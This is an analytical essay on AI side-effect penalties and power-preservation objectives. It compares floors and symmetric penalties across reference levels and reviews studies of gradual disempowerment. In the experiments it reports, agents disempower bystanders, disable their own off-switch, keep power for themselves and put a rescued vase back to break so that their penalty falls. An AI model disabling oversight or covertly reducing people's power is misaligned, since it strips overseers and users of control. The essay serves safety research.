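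Yang and colleagues checked whether this depended on where the people were going by moving the key and the star around the first layout to produce 110 variations. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The rate fell as low as 27 percent in the later version's random layouts, which makes sense because the hand-designed grids all contained a bottleneck that the assistant could block. The result of 106 out of 110 therefore applies to a layout with such a bottleneck and to simulated people who followed fixed route-planning rules.

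Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's power. This assistant was far better for the bystander than the one that served only the user. It learned to increase the bystander's power in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on that power in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

A sum of bits can still hide a loss. If the bystander falls from 3 bits to 1 while the user rises from 1 to 3, the sum remains 4. A floor on each person's power would count the bystander's two lost bits in full. It should also limit the user's power less than maximizing the sum does. If the assistant that maximizes the sum keeps the bystander at or above the reference level, an assistant that maximizes the user's power subject to the floor could behave the same way, so at its best it gives the user at least as much power, and often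 more. Yang and colleagues did not test such a floor, and the argument concerns the user's power, which need not translate into reward. In the hallway, stepping aside would have satisfied the floor without any loss to the user.

The symmetric penalty, applied to each person, would also discourage blocking the hallway. However, it would penalize the assistant for increasing the user's power, which is the assistant's whole purpose in these experiments.

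### How many people's gains can repay one person's loss?

Heitzig and Potham take a middle course. They combine everyone's power into one figure in a way that gives the most weight to those who have least. If person $h$ has $I_h$ bits of power, the aggregate at a given moment is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. Each person adds a term to the sum that shrinks as their power grows, and a smaller sum means a higher aggregate. Someone with no power at all adds 1. With $\xi = 1$, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2 and someone with 10 bits adds about 0.001. Since no term can fall below zero, even unlimited gains to a powerful person reduce the sum only slightly.

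Suppose that two people have one binary choice each, or 1 bit, and $\xi = 1$. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the aggregate is 0. If the AI takes away the first person's choice and gives the second person 10 bits, or 1,024 options, the sum becomes 1 + 0.001 and the aggregate falls to about −0.001. The aggregate would stay below zero however many options the second person received, because the first person already adds 1 to the sum. Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ in their 2025 paper to protect a person's last binary choice in this way, and they relate this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights.

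With three people, the protection fails at this value of $\xi$. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5 and an aggregate of −0.58. If one of them drops to zero while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, and the aggregate improves to −0.32. In general, when one person and $k$ others start with 1 bit each, no gains to the others can repay the loss of that person's bit if

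$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}\le 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

The left side of the first inequality is the sum before the loss, and the sum after the loss always exceeds 1. With $\xi = 3$, the protection holds against gains to seven other people. For it to hold against gains to about eight billion, $\xi$ must be about 33. At that value, one person with 1 bit adds as much to the sum as more than eight billion people with 2 bits each, so the AI would attend almost exclusively to whoever has the least power.

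The protection also depends on everyone else having at least 1 bit to begin with. Suppose Ann has 1 bit and Ben has none, again with $\xi = 1$, so their sum is 1.5. If the AI takes Ann's only choice and gives Ben 2 bits, the sum falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. People with many options get much weaker protection. If Ann and Ben each have 100 options, the AI can take one from Ann as long as it gives Ben two. If Ben starts with 200 instead, it has to give him five.

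Even with a very large $\xi$, the AI could swap two people's levels of power without changing the aggregate, because Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom requires the aggregate to depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it. If Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1, and the AI exchanges their positions, Ann loses three quarters of her options but the aggregate stays the same. Anonymity is a natural requirement for comparing whole societies, where it keeps the AI from favoring particular people, but it means that a floor on the aggregate does not protect Ann from this loss.

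A floor on each person's power protects Ann, but it also protects existing inequality. Suppose instead that Ann has 4 bits and Ben has 2, and that the AI can bring both to 3. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate rises from 1.68 to 2 bits. A floor on each person's power counts Ann's one-bit loss but not Ben's gain, so a hard floor forbids the change. Plans A and B raised the same problem for goals. The problem is most troubling when one person's options consist of power over another, as when Ann holds the only key to Ben's room. Heitzig and Potham leave people's capacity to affect one another's power for later research.

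Economists have disagreed in a similar way about what people owe future generations. In a 1991 lecture on sustainability, Robert Solow argued that each generation should leave the next the capacity to be as well off as it is. On this view, a generation may use up a mineral if it leaves enough equipment or knowledge in its place. Advocates of strong sustainability reply that some things, such as a stable climate, have no substitute and need their own protection. Solow also thought that people could reasonably preserve a particular landscape for its own sake, separately from the general obligation.

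A designer could protect people's power in much the same way, with a floor under each person's total power and further floors under a few options that nothing else can replace. The AI renovating the building could then swap four of a tenant's rooms for four others, but not if the rooms it took away included the only bathroom.

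## How does each rule treat gains in people's power?

Both rules penalize an AI for closing a person's door, but only the symmetric penalty also applies to opening one, and to most other kinds of help. Suppose an AI tutor teaches someone a language, which raises the number of jobs they could take from eight to 32 and adds 2 bits to their power. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 10, the symmetric penalty deducts 20 points, as much as if the tutor had put six of the eight jobs out of reach. It penalizes curing a chronic illness that the person already had when the AI started work for the same reason. The floor neither penalizes nor rewards either kind of help, so whether the AI teaches or cures anyone depends on its task.

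The symmetric penalty can also be larger for lasting help than for brief help. Krakovna and colleagues subtracted their penalty at every step. With the starting-state or no-action reference, a one-bit gain that never fades therefore incurs a one-bit penalty at every step, for a discounted total of 100 bits at a discount factor of 0.99. A tutor is thus penalized far more for teaching someone to translate than for translating one letter. This repeated penalty may also give an AI a reason to take the gain back. With the stepwise reference, the same gain is penalized only once.

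### A robot, a key and a door

Heitzig and Potham trained their door-opening robot in two phases. It first learned how the simulated person would move when trying to reach each open cell, then learned its own behavior using a reward calculated from the person's power in each situation. It got no direct reward for touching the key. In all five runs it still learned the whole sequence, from fetching the key to stepping aside, because giving the person access to new cells raised measured power the most. Five runs in one small world with one simulated person are weak evidence about larger settings, but they show that rewarding gains in a person's power can be enough to make a robot help.

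Neither rule rewards a robot for increasing people's power. Suppose this world has eight cells on each side of the door, and the robot has no reward except the penalty. Under the symmetric penalty, the robot loses $\lambda$ points for unlocking the door and none for standing idle, so it stands idle. Under the floor, it loses no points either way and has no reason to prefer either action. If moving also lost it even a small fraction of a point, it would stand idle.

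The rules also differ on the last step, moving out of the way. Suppose the robot has unlocked the door but still stands in the doorway. The person can reach only the original eight cells and has 3 bits, exactly the reference level. A robot with Heitzig and Potham's reward steps aside to add the fourth bit. The floor gives the robot no reason to move, and the symmetric penalty gives it a reason to stay, because a fourth bit would put the person above the reference level.

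This changes when the robot has a task. Suppose it earns 5 points for collecting a parcel from the far room. It can unlock the door and leave it open, or crawl through a service hatch that is too small for the person. Using the hatch takes longer and loses the robot 1 point.

| Route | Person's power afterwards | Result under the floor | Symmetric, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Symmetric, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
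| Through the door | 4 bits | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Through the hatch | 3 bits | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the floor rule, the robot uses the door at any penalty weight, and the person gains eight cells as a side effect. Under the symmetric penalty, it uses the hatch whenever $\lambda$ is above 1, giving up a point to avoid helping the person. But if the hatch were the quicker route, the robot would use it under the floor rule too, and the person would stay behind a locked door.

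A designer who wants the AI to help people on purpose, not just by accident, has to make helping part of the task. If the AI earns 1 point for each bit it adds to someone's power, the floor doesn't change that reward. The symmetric penalty reduces it to $1-\lambda$ points per bit, so when the weight $\lambda$ is above 1, the AI loses points by adding to that person's power.

### Gains that may be losses

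The best reason to penalize gains anyway is that the measure of power may be wrong, and people's approval is a poor check on it. *Who's in Charge?* studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that conversations with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings. It concludes that training an AI for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently favor behavior that undermines people's power in the long run.

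Time savings can be similarly misleading. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared two versions of the programming tool GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that does the work as an agent. The agent cut average task time by 61.7 percent and programmers' reported workload by 57.4 percent. The programmers' code was not significantly more correct, and they shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision, which Appelt and Glauben see as a warning sign of over-reliance and lost skills. A measure that includes the faster work but not any later loss of skill would count this as a gain.

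The symmetric penalty has an advantage when a measured gain in power is false, because it applies to any change in the measure. When an AI replaces an eight-way lottery with one fixed result, Heitzig and Potham's measure adds 3 false bits. The symmetric penalty applies to this increase, but the floor does not.

But it charges just as much for 3 real bits. Suppose that an apparent gain has a chance $q$ of being a loss, and that such a loss would be $L$ times as bad as a real gain would be good. Allowing the change is better on average when

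$$q < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, a ban makes sense only when more than one apparent gain in ten is false. That seems unlikely for unlocking doors, but much more plausible for changes to how a whole society makes decisions, where the measure is less reliable and mistakes are harder to reverse.

The chance of a mistake also depends on whether the AI seeks out actions that its measure overrates. Heitzig and Potham expect that their measure will miss subtle aspects of power, and that an AI that fully maximized it might drive those aspects to undesirable states. Their robot therefore maximizes only softly, choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always. At the setting in their gridworld, an action that seems to add one more bit of long-term power than another is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely. An action that falsely seems to add three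 more bits is about 33,000 times as likely, so soft maximization is weak protection against large errors. Under a floor, the AI gets no credit for false bits above the reference, so it fixes the lottery only if that happens to help with its task.

The exception is an AI that offsets a real loss with a gain elsewhere. Suppose someone can choose freely among eight holiday destinations (3 bits), while a draw they cannot influence assigns them one of eight jobs (−3 bits). Their total power is zero. An AI then removes four of the destinations and replaces the draw with a fixed job, which raises the total to 2 bits. A floor on the total registers no loss, although the person has half as many destinations and no more control over their job. Separate floors on each goal do register the loss, because four destinations and seven jobs are now impossible.

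### When more options mean less power

A long menu can also reduce someone's power. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, a person with $k$ options, each of which attains a different goal, picks the one they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Their power is then

$$I(k)=\log_2\left[k\left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}\right)^{\zeta}\right]$$

Another option raises the first factor, because there is one more goal to attain, and lowers the second, because mistakes become more likely. The two effects balance when $1/k=\zeta/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which gives

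$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, a person's power is 2.1 bits with 8 options, peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. An AI that increases the number of options from 8 to 19 is penalized for about 0.3 bits under the symmetric penalty and not at all under the floor. The floor's penalty applies from 46 options onward. At 100 options, both rules penalize the AI for about 0.6 bits, because the person has less power than at the start.

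So overload is not a reason to penalize gains if the measure accounts for human error. Channel capacity ignores error and would count the change from 8 options to 100 as a gain of 3.6 bits. The AI may also be able to prevent the loss while keeping all 100 options. For example, it could sort them into ten groups of ten, so that the person picks a group and then an option. If each pick is as reliable as a choice from a ten-item menu, power rises to about 4.5 bits.

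### New means of harm, and power the AI keeps

Some gains in power are real but dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give a person a pill causing a permanent coma. The pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes all the others. When the person has 100 options and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

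Whether a floor penalizes giving a person the pill depends on how far ahead the AI looks. Suppose the person has a one in a thousand chance of taking it at each step. One step ahead, the extra option slightly outweighs the risk, so expected power rises and the penalty is zero. A hundred steps ahead, the person has a 9.5 percent chance of being in a coma, and expected power is about 0.6 bits lower than without the pill. A floor with a long enough horizon therefore penalizes giving the pill without penalizing gains in general.

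Harm to other people is harder to handle because it may be both rare and severe. Suppose an AI gives Ann a master key, and there is a 1 percent chance that she will use it to reduce Ben from eight options to one. Ben's expected loss is 0.03 bits. A floor with a tolerance of 0.1 bits permits this, and a soft floor with $\lambda=10$ subtracts only 0.3 points. If the key adds 1 bit to Ann's own power, the symmetric penalty subtracts another 10 points and probably prevents the gift, but it also subtracts 10 points for a bicycle that adds 1 bit to her power. A limit on the chance of a large loss would be more precise. If the AI may not create more than a 0.1 percent chance that anyone loses over a bit, it can give Ann the bicycle but not the key.

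The AI may also gain more power than people do. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls one aspect of the world. In every box, fewer than half of the switches have labels people can read. The robot gives those switches to the person and keeps the rest, since passing on switches that nobody can use would only delay the next box. It ends up with more power than the person, and it flips its own switches if it has to in order to reach the next box. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when people's power grows too.

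Neither rule counts power the robot keeps for itself, because each calculates people's power as if the robot stood idle from then on. This is a problem for anyone who doesn't trust what the robot will do later, and penalizing people's gains makes it worse. Suppose a box contains ten switches, four of them readable, and the robot's task is to open it. The symmetric penalty is 4 bits if the robot hands over the four readable switches and zero if it keeps all ten. Under the floor, the penalty is zero in both cases. A separate penalty on the robot's own gains in power would address this directly.

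### The off-switch

The early experiments tested such a penalty on the AI's own gains, and the clearest evidence for it came from the off-switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch gridworld with the no-action reference, every agent penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while every agent penalized for any difference left it alone.

This happens because they measured value for the agent. If the agent does nothing, the switch ends the episode early and the agent can attain nothing more, so the reference value is close to zero. If it disables the switch, it can reach many more states, which counts as a gain. The truncated difference therefore imposes no penalty to offset the reward for reaching the goal, while the absolute difference imposes a large one.

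The result also depends on the reference level and on what shutdown does. With the starting-state reference, all versions left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. In a different gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, the two functions did not divide the agents this way. Krakovna and colleagues add that a penalty on all differences can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on decreases does.

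*Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring what humanity can attain, but calls that complicated and uses the agent's abilities as a proxy, which it finds gives more desirable behavior. Disabling an off-switch, though, increases the agent's abilities and reduces people's power. Suppose a person can reach eight places and can have the AI on or off in any of them. That makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. If the AI disables the switch, eight outcomes, or 3 bits, remain. A floor on people's power therefore penalizes disabling the switch, which a floor on the agent's abilities allowed, so the experiment gives no reason to penalize gains in people's power.

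This only works if "the AI is off" is on the list of goals. If the list contains only places, as in the key-and-door experiment, disabling the switch doesn't change the measure. A floor on total power also lets other gains offset the loss. If an AI disables its switch but opens enough doors to give the person 16 places, they still have 16 outcomes, so the total stays at 4 bits. That meets the floor and makes the symmetric penalty on the total zero. People's ability to switch the AI off therefore needs its own floor under either rule.

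### Assistants trained to empower people

A strict ban on gains would rule out AI systems whose purpose is to increase what people can do, and researchers have begun to build such systems. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes Empower, a language-model programming assistant. When a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. Empower learns to write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

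To find that point, a second language model estimates how probable each stretch of the existing code is. The assistant trains on the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. Training needed no human ratings. It used 4,138 programming-contest problems, each with an attempted solution that a language model wrote in place of a human.

In a simulated test on 554 new problems, another language model played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding a little code of its own. Empower nearly tripled the programmer's success rate compared with an assistant with conventional fine-tuning, an average increase of 192 percent. If someone's chance of attaining each goal on their list rose by that factor, their power in Heitzig and Potham's measure would increase by about 3.1 bits with $\zeta=2$. At $\lambda=2$, the symmetric penalty for that increase would be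 more than 6 points.

Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. They worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and with each assistant for 15. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which assistant was which. Seventy-eight percent of the participants said they would enjoy using Empower more.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
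|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Because Empower made fewer suggestions, these figures imply that each person accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. That fits the explanation in the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting ones. Participants didn't rate Empower's suggestions as significantly more relevant, and all the tasks were contest problems, which differ from ordinary programming.

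The study measured preferences and editing, so it doesn't show whether anyone could do more afterwards. Both tests compared Empower with another assistant rather than with no assistant. The 25 minutes of solo work aren't a fair comparison because they came first and were spent on the same problem. So it is still unknown how much programmers would lose under a ban on gains relative to having no assistant.

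## What does each rule do when people's power keeps falling?

People can lose power for years without any AI causing it. In a town that young people are leaving, shops, bus routes and employers disappear every year. Suppose a resident has 3 bits of power on the day the council switches on an AI. Without the AI, the resident would lose 0.1 bits a year and have 2 bits after 10 years, or four sure options instead of eight. The AI can prevent each year's loss by running a bus service that year, but the resident permanently loses 0.1 bits for every year it doesn't.

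The table gives the penalty in year 10, with the ten-year total in brackets. By then, the resident still has 3 bits if the AI has run the buses every year, but has fallen to 2 if the AI has been idle.

| Reference level | Value in year 10 | Floor, idle | Floor, buses | Symmetric, idle | Symmetric, buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3 bits | 1 (5.5) | 0 (0) | 1 (5.5) | 0 (0) |
| No action | 2 bits | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (5.5) |
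| Stepwise | 2 bits if idle, 2.9 with buses | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.1 (1) |

With the starting-state reference, both rules give the AI the same reason to run the buses, because they are identical whenever power is below the reference. They differ only once the fall has stopped. If the AI then raised the resident's power above the reference, to 4 bits, the symmetric penalty would be 1 bit and the floor penalty would be zero. Both rules give the AI a reason to stop a decline whatever its cause, even if people chose it.

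The no-action reference falls along with the townspeople's power, so the rules differ from the first year onward. The floor permits the bus service but gives the AI no reason to run it. The symmetric penalty discourages the service and may give the AI a reason to undo a rescue it has already made. This penalty is smaller with the stepwise reference, because it counts only the 0.1 bits that each year's service adds.

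Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. They think the AI should remove it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. They explain that such penalties rest on the assumption that the world is already arranged to suit people. During a long decline in people's power, that assumption becomes less accurate every year.

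A falling no-action reference also leaves the AI more room to do harm. If the AI has kept the resident at 3 bits for ten years, it can take away four of their eight options for its own purposes and still meet the floor. By year 30 the reference is 0 bits, so the AI could leave the resident with a single option.

Even with the starting state as the reference, the AI rescues the resident only if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose running the buses lowers its task reward by 0.5 points a year and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 2. One year of service prevents a loss of 0.1 bits, which reduces that year's penalty by 0.2 points. An AI that considers only the current year therefore never runs the buses, however much power the resident has already lost. Because the loss would be permanent, an AI that considers three years counts a total reduction of 0.6 points from that year of service, so it runs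 the buses.

A short horizon also hides the difference between a bus service that ends when the AI does and a lasting improvement such as a new road. To discourage this kind of dependence on their own robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume that at any time it has a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random, or even one that minimizes people's power. The robot would then have a reason to prefer help that lasts without it.

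### Small losses that add up

An AI can also cause a decline itself, in steps too small to violate a rule. A hard floor with the stepwise reference and a tolerance of 0.02 bits per step lets the AI remove up to about 1.4 percent of the resident's options at each step. At that rate, the resident loses 1 bit, or half their options, after 50 steps and falls from 3 bits to zero after 150, without the AI ever violating the floor. The floor doesn't limit the total loss because each loss lowers the reference for the next step.

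A symmetric rule with the same reference and tolerance permits the same 50 losses, so the floor's asymmetry does not cause this problem. The symmetric rule also permits 50 gains of 0.02 bits each, so an AI could avoid the penalty for helping people by helping them slowly.

A soft floor without a tolerance removes the advantage of small steps. With the stepwise reference and $\lambda=10$, the AI's penalty for a one-bit loss is 10 points, whether the loss happens in one step or 50. With the starting-state reference, or the no-action reference in an otherwise stable town, each loss counts again at every later step, so over 50 steps the shortfalls add up to 25.5 bits and the penalty to 255 points. With either of these two references and the same tolerance, a hard floor blocks the second step, which would bring the shortfall to 0.04 bits.

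But the no-action reference detects the accumulated loss only if a single AI causes all of it. If 50 AIs each reduce people's power by 0.02 bits, each one can pass when its designer compares the world with and without that AI.

Turner has described a case like this, in which people switch on a series of systems that maximize clicks on advertisements. Each one pushes the world toward more clicking, which makes most other goals slightly harder to achieve. Finally, people switch on a weak but well-meaning AI that barely helps. It passes the test of non-obstruction because they are no worse off with it than without it, yet they have much less control over their lives than before the first system. The weak AI might also have helped them far more then.

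Turner proposes comparing people's situation with an earlier one, such as that of the early twenty-first century, rather than with the world without the latest AI. If every AI used the same date, each would measure the whole loss since then, so a newly built AI would start with a shortfall it had not caused. Under a soft floor this does little harm, because a shortfall that no available action can change lowers every action's score equally and does not affect which one the AI chooses. Under a hard floor, however, the shortfall can leave the AI with no permitted action.

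### When another system locks in its goal

A reference can also move suddenly. Suppose people could score 60 on each of three goals. Another company's AI then commits the world to the first goal in ways that people cannot reverse, and the scores they can reach become 95, 20 and 20. The council's AI is powerful enough to restore all three to 60.

If the council's AI has a hard floor under each goal with the stepwise reference, it may not undo the commitment. The reference scores are now 95, 20 and 20, and undoing it would lower the first by 35 points. The no-action reference gives the same result if the other company would have built its system anyway. In either case, the AI must also avoid any other work that would weaken the commitment. The symmetric penalty discourages undoing it even more, because it counts the two 40-point gains as well as the 35-point loss.

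A floor on the total would allow the repair, since the sum of the scores rises from 135 to 180. Separate floors with the starting-state reference would also allow it, because leaving the commitment alone produces two shortfalls of 40 points. Separate floors protect people from bad swaps, but if the reference moves after a bad swap, they preserve the swap's result.

### Gradual disempowerment

Whole societies could lose power in this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI trying to seize power. These systems now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income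 goes to labor. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens.

Repairing a loss of power in one area can cause a loss in another. If the state pays benefits to people who have lost their wages to AI, they regain an income but come to rely on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

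Kulveit and colleagues point out that this drift can occur while every AI follows its own specification. Competition is a large part of the reason, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not. Competition also makes the no-action reference a poor baseline. If one haulage company's AI stood idle, a rival's AI might put the same dispatchers out of work. Comparing the world with and without the first AI then shows almost no loss, and the same is true for the rival's AI, so both meet the floor even though the dispatchers lose their jobs.

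What we measure matters as much as the reference level. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may become richer while losing their share of influence. A floor on total power could miss relative disempowerment if new things to buy and places to visit outnumber the political goals people can no longer achieve. Separate floors on economic and political influence would be more likely to catch it.

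Such floors need measurements, and many of these systems have no external reference point. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of legislation. None of these is measured in bits, so a designer would still have to decide how large a change counts as a loss.

The decline might also be less steady than in the town example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption as people lose power. If the losses came in bursts instead, a per-step tolerance would catch more of them.

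### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence about disempowerment on a smaller scale, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly rates a conversation's potential to have these effects, from none to severe. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. On a test set, over 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

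| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The first row shows the most common of the three severe kinds, which occurs in about one conversation in 1,300. The study treats the other two figures as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, but less than 1 percent of those about software did.

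Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. A shift toward riskier topics cannot fully explain the rise, since rates also increased within those topics. New models, changes in who gives feedback, and changes in how willing people are to confide in an AI may have contributed, but the study could not separate these causes.

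None of these figures shows that anyone's power fell below a reference level. The study explicitly defines disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities. In one of its examples, someone asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misstates their view. The study counts this as disempowerment, although the person could still write their own comment. By Heitzig and Potham's measures of power, the person has lost nothing if that option remains as available as before.

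The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a person's gradual decline. Its authors expect repeated instances to compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs may end up in situations that reflect those beliefs rather than their values.

The rates show why a tolerance works badly when it is applied to the average loss per conversation. Even if every conversation in the first row reduced its user's empowerment by a whole bit, the average loss would be less than 0.001 bits, far below a tolerance of 0.02. At 100 million conversations a day, the study's illustrative figure, about 76,000 would be in that row. To protect those users, a designer would have to apply the tolerance to each person over a long period.

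### A simulation of small nudges

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, modeled how small influences can accumulate. In their simulations, a person chose among four options 10,000 times. All four gave the same average reward in the long run, but the value the person placed on each drifted at random. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four at similar rates.

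The researchers then added an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most and slightly raises that option's value. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet a single option came to dominate because the nudges reinforced whatever was already ahead, while random changes partly cancel out. The effect was weaker but still occurred when the AI knew only the person's original values. When the researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift an option's value, the person's choices stayed more varied. They call this result trivial, but it matters here because the limit applies to the accumulated change, unlike a tolerance that resets at every step.

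The simulations model narrowing choice more than shrinking power. All four options remain open throughout, so channel capacity stays at 2 bits. Effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, falls toward zero as the person increasingly chooses one option. A floor on what people could do would therefore miss the change. The results show that a weak but consistent influence can outweigh a stronger random one. They don't show how strongly real AI systems influence people, because the researchers built the nudging into the model.

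Mitelut and colleagues also propose an objective that compares each goal's value with its value one step earlier. The AI adds up the values of a person's goals, but multiplies a goal's value by a penalty factor at any step where it has fallen. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and a goal falls from 10 to 5. If it falls in 50 equal steps, its value is halved at every step, and its total score is about 186. If it falls all at once in the first step, its value is halved only at that step, and its total over the same 50 steps is 247.5. The formula discourages slow erosion, but the AI scores higher if it causes the same loss suddenly.

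### When a hard floor permits nothing

A hard floor at the starting level works only while the AI can keep people at that level. Suppose the bus service can slow the resident's decline from 0.1 bits a year to 0.04 but cannot stop it. After one year, the best possible result is 2.96 bits. Every option, including doing nothing, leaves the resident below the 3-bit floor, so the rule forbids them all. A tolerance of 0.1 bits only delays the problem until year 3, when the shortfall reaches 0.12 bits.

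The AI's next step depends on how its programmers handled this case. If it does nothing whenever it finds no permitted action, the strict rule produces the larger loss, because the resident has 2 bits in year 10 instead of the 2.6 they would have had with the bus service.

The other two references are less prone to this. With the stepwise reference, doing nothing meets the floor by definition. With the no-action reference, doing nothing also meets the floor until the AI makes a mistake it cannot repair. If it wrecks the town's only bridge, the resident may stay below the reference whatever the AI does afterward.

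A soft floor gives the AI a reason to limit losses whenever people are below the reference, because every bit recovered lowers its penalty. In the example, each year of bus service prevents a loss of 0.06 bits. With $\lambda=10$, this lowers the penalty by 0.6 points in that year and every later year. But the AI will still abandon the buses for any task with a large enough reward.

A least-shortfall rule is stricter. The AI obeys the hard floor whenever it can, and otherwise takes the action that leaves people closest to it. The resident then gets the bus service however much the AI could earn by doing something else. But in a permanent decline, people's power never returns to the floor, so the AI must always put saving another 0.001 bits ahead of its task. The designer could let the AI choose among actions within 0.02 bits of the best one, although these small concessions could add up too.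 With several people, the designer also has to decide how to combine their shortfalls. Two people who each lose 0.5 bits have lost more in total than one who loses 0.9, but the single loss may be worse.

Neither remedy protects gains that people make after the AI starts work. If the resident reaches 4 bits and the AI then takes away 0.02 bits at a time, a floor at the starting state's 3 bits doesn't count the first 50 losses. A reference that rises with each gain and never falls would count every loss. But like the never-decrease constraint, it makes each temporary gain a new minimum, so a summer ferry that adds 0.2 bits would leave a shortfall of 0.2 bits every winter.

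Using the average of the previous ten years would soften this effect, but it would also weaken the response to a steady decline. If power falls by 0.1 bits a year, then after ten years the average stays 0.55 bits above the current level, so the yearly penalty stops growing no matter how far power falls.

Separate rising references also change the case of the locked-in goal. The references become 95, 60 and 60, the highest scores people have been able to attain on each goal. Leaving the commitment in place produces shortfalls totaling 80 points, while undoing it produces a single shortfall of 35. A hard floor forbids both. A soft floor and a least-shortfall rule that adds up the shortfalls both favor undoing the commitment, so a rising reference is more useful with either of these than with a hard floor alone.

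## Does either rule reward an AI for cancelling its own effects?

An AI can sometimes lower its penalty by reversing a change it has made, which researchers call offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in the gridworld with the vase on a conveyor belt. The AI earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps, so it has time left after the rescue. An AI with no side-effect penalty nearly always leaves the vase safely off the belt. With some penalties, the AI takes the vase off, collects the points, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

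No version of the penalty caused the AI to cancel its own effects with the starting-state or stepwise reference. With the no-action reference, the result depended on the function and on whether the measure discounted states that take longer to reach.

| Version with the no-action reference | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, absolute difference | puts the vase back | puts the vase back |
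| Relative reachability, truncated difference | puts the vase back | leaves it safe |
| Attainable utility, absolute difference | puts the vase back | not tested |
| Attainable utility, truncated difference | mixed | not tested |
| Unreachability | puts the vase back | leaves it safe |

In the no-action scenario the vase breaks, so rescuing it lets the AI reach many states with an intact vase that it could not have reached otherwise. The absolute difference penalizes these gains at every step until the vase breaks, so under every absolute version the AI puts the vase back on the belt. The truncated difference includes only losses. Without discounting there is no loss, because the AI can still reach the states with a broken vase by returning the vase to the belt. With discounting, the few extra steps this takes count as a small loss. If a state is five steps farther away, its reachability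 falls from 1 to about 0.95, and the AI incurs this loss at every step. Moving carries no penalty in this gridworld, so even a tiny loss is enough to make the AI break the vase.

Undiscounted relative reachability gives the cleanest comparison of the two functions, because the version that leaves the vase safe and the one that puts it back differ only in which function they use. The evidence from attainable utility is weaker because its truncated version avoided offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues say was probably because learning had not converged.

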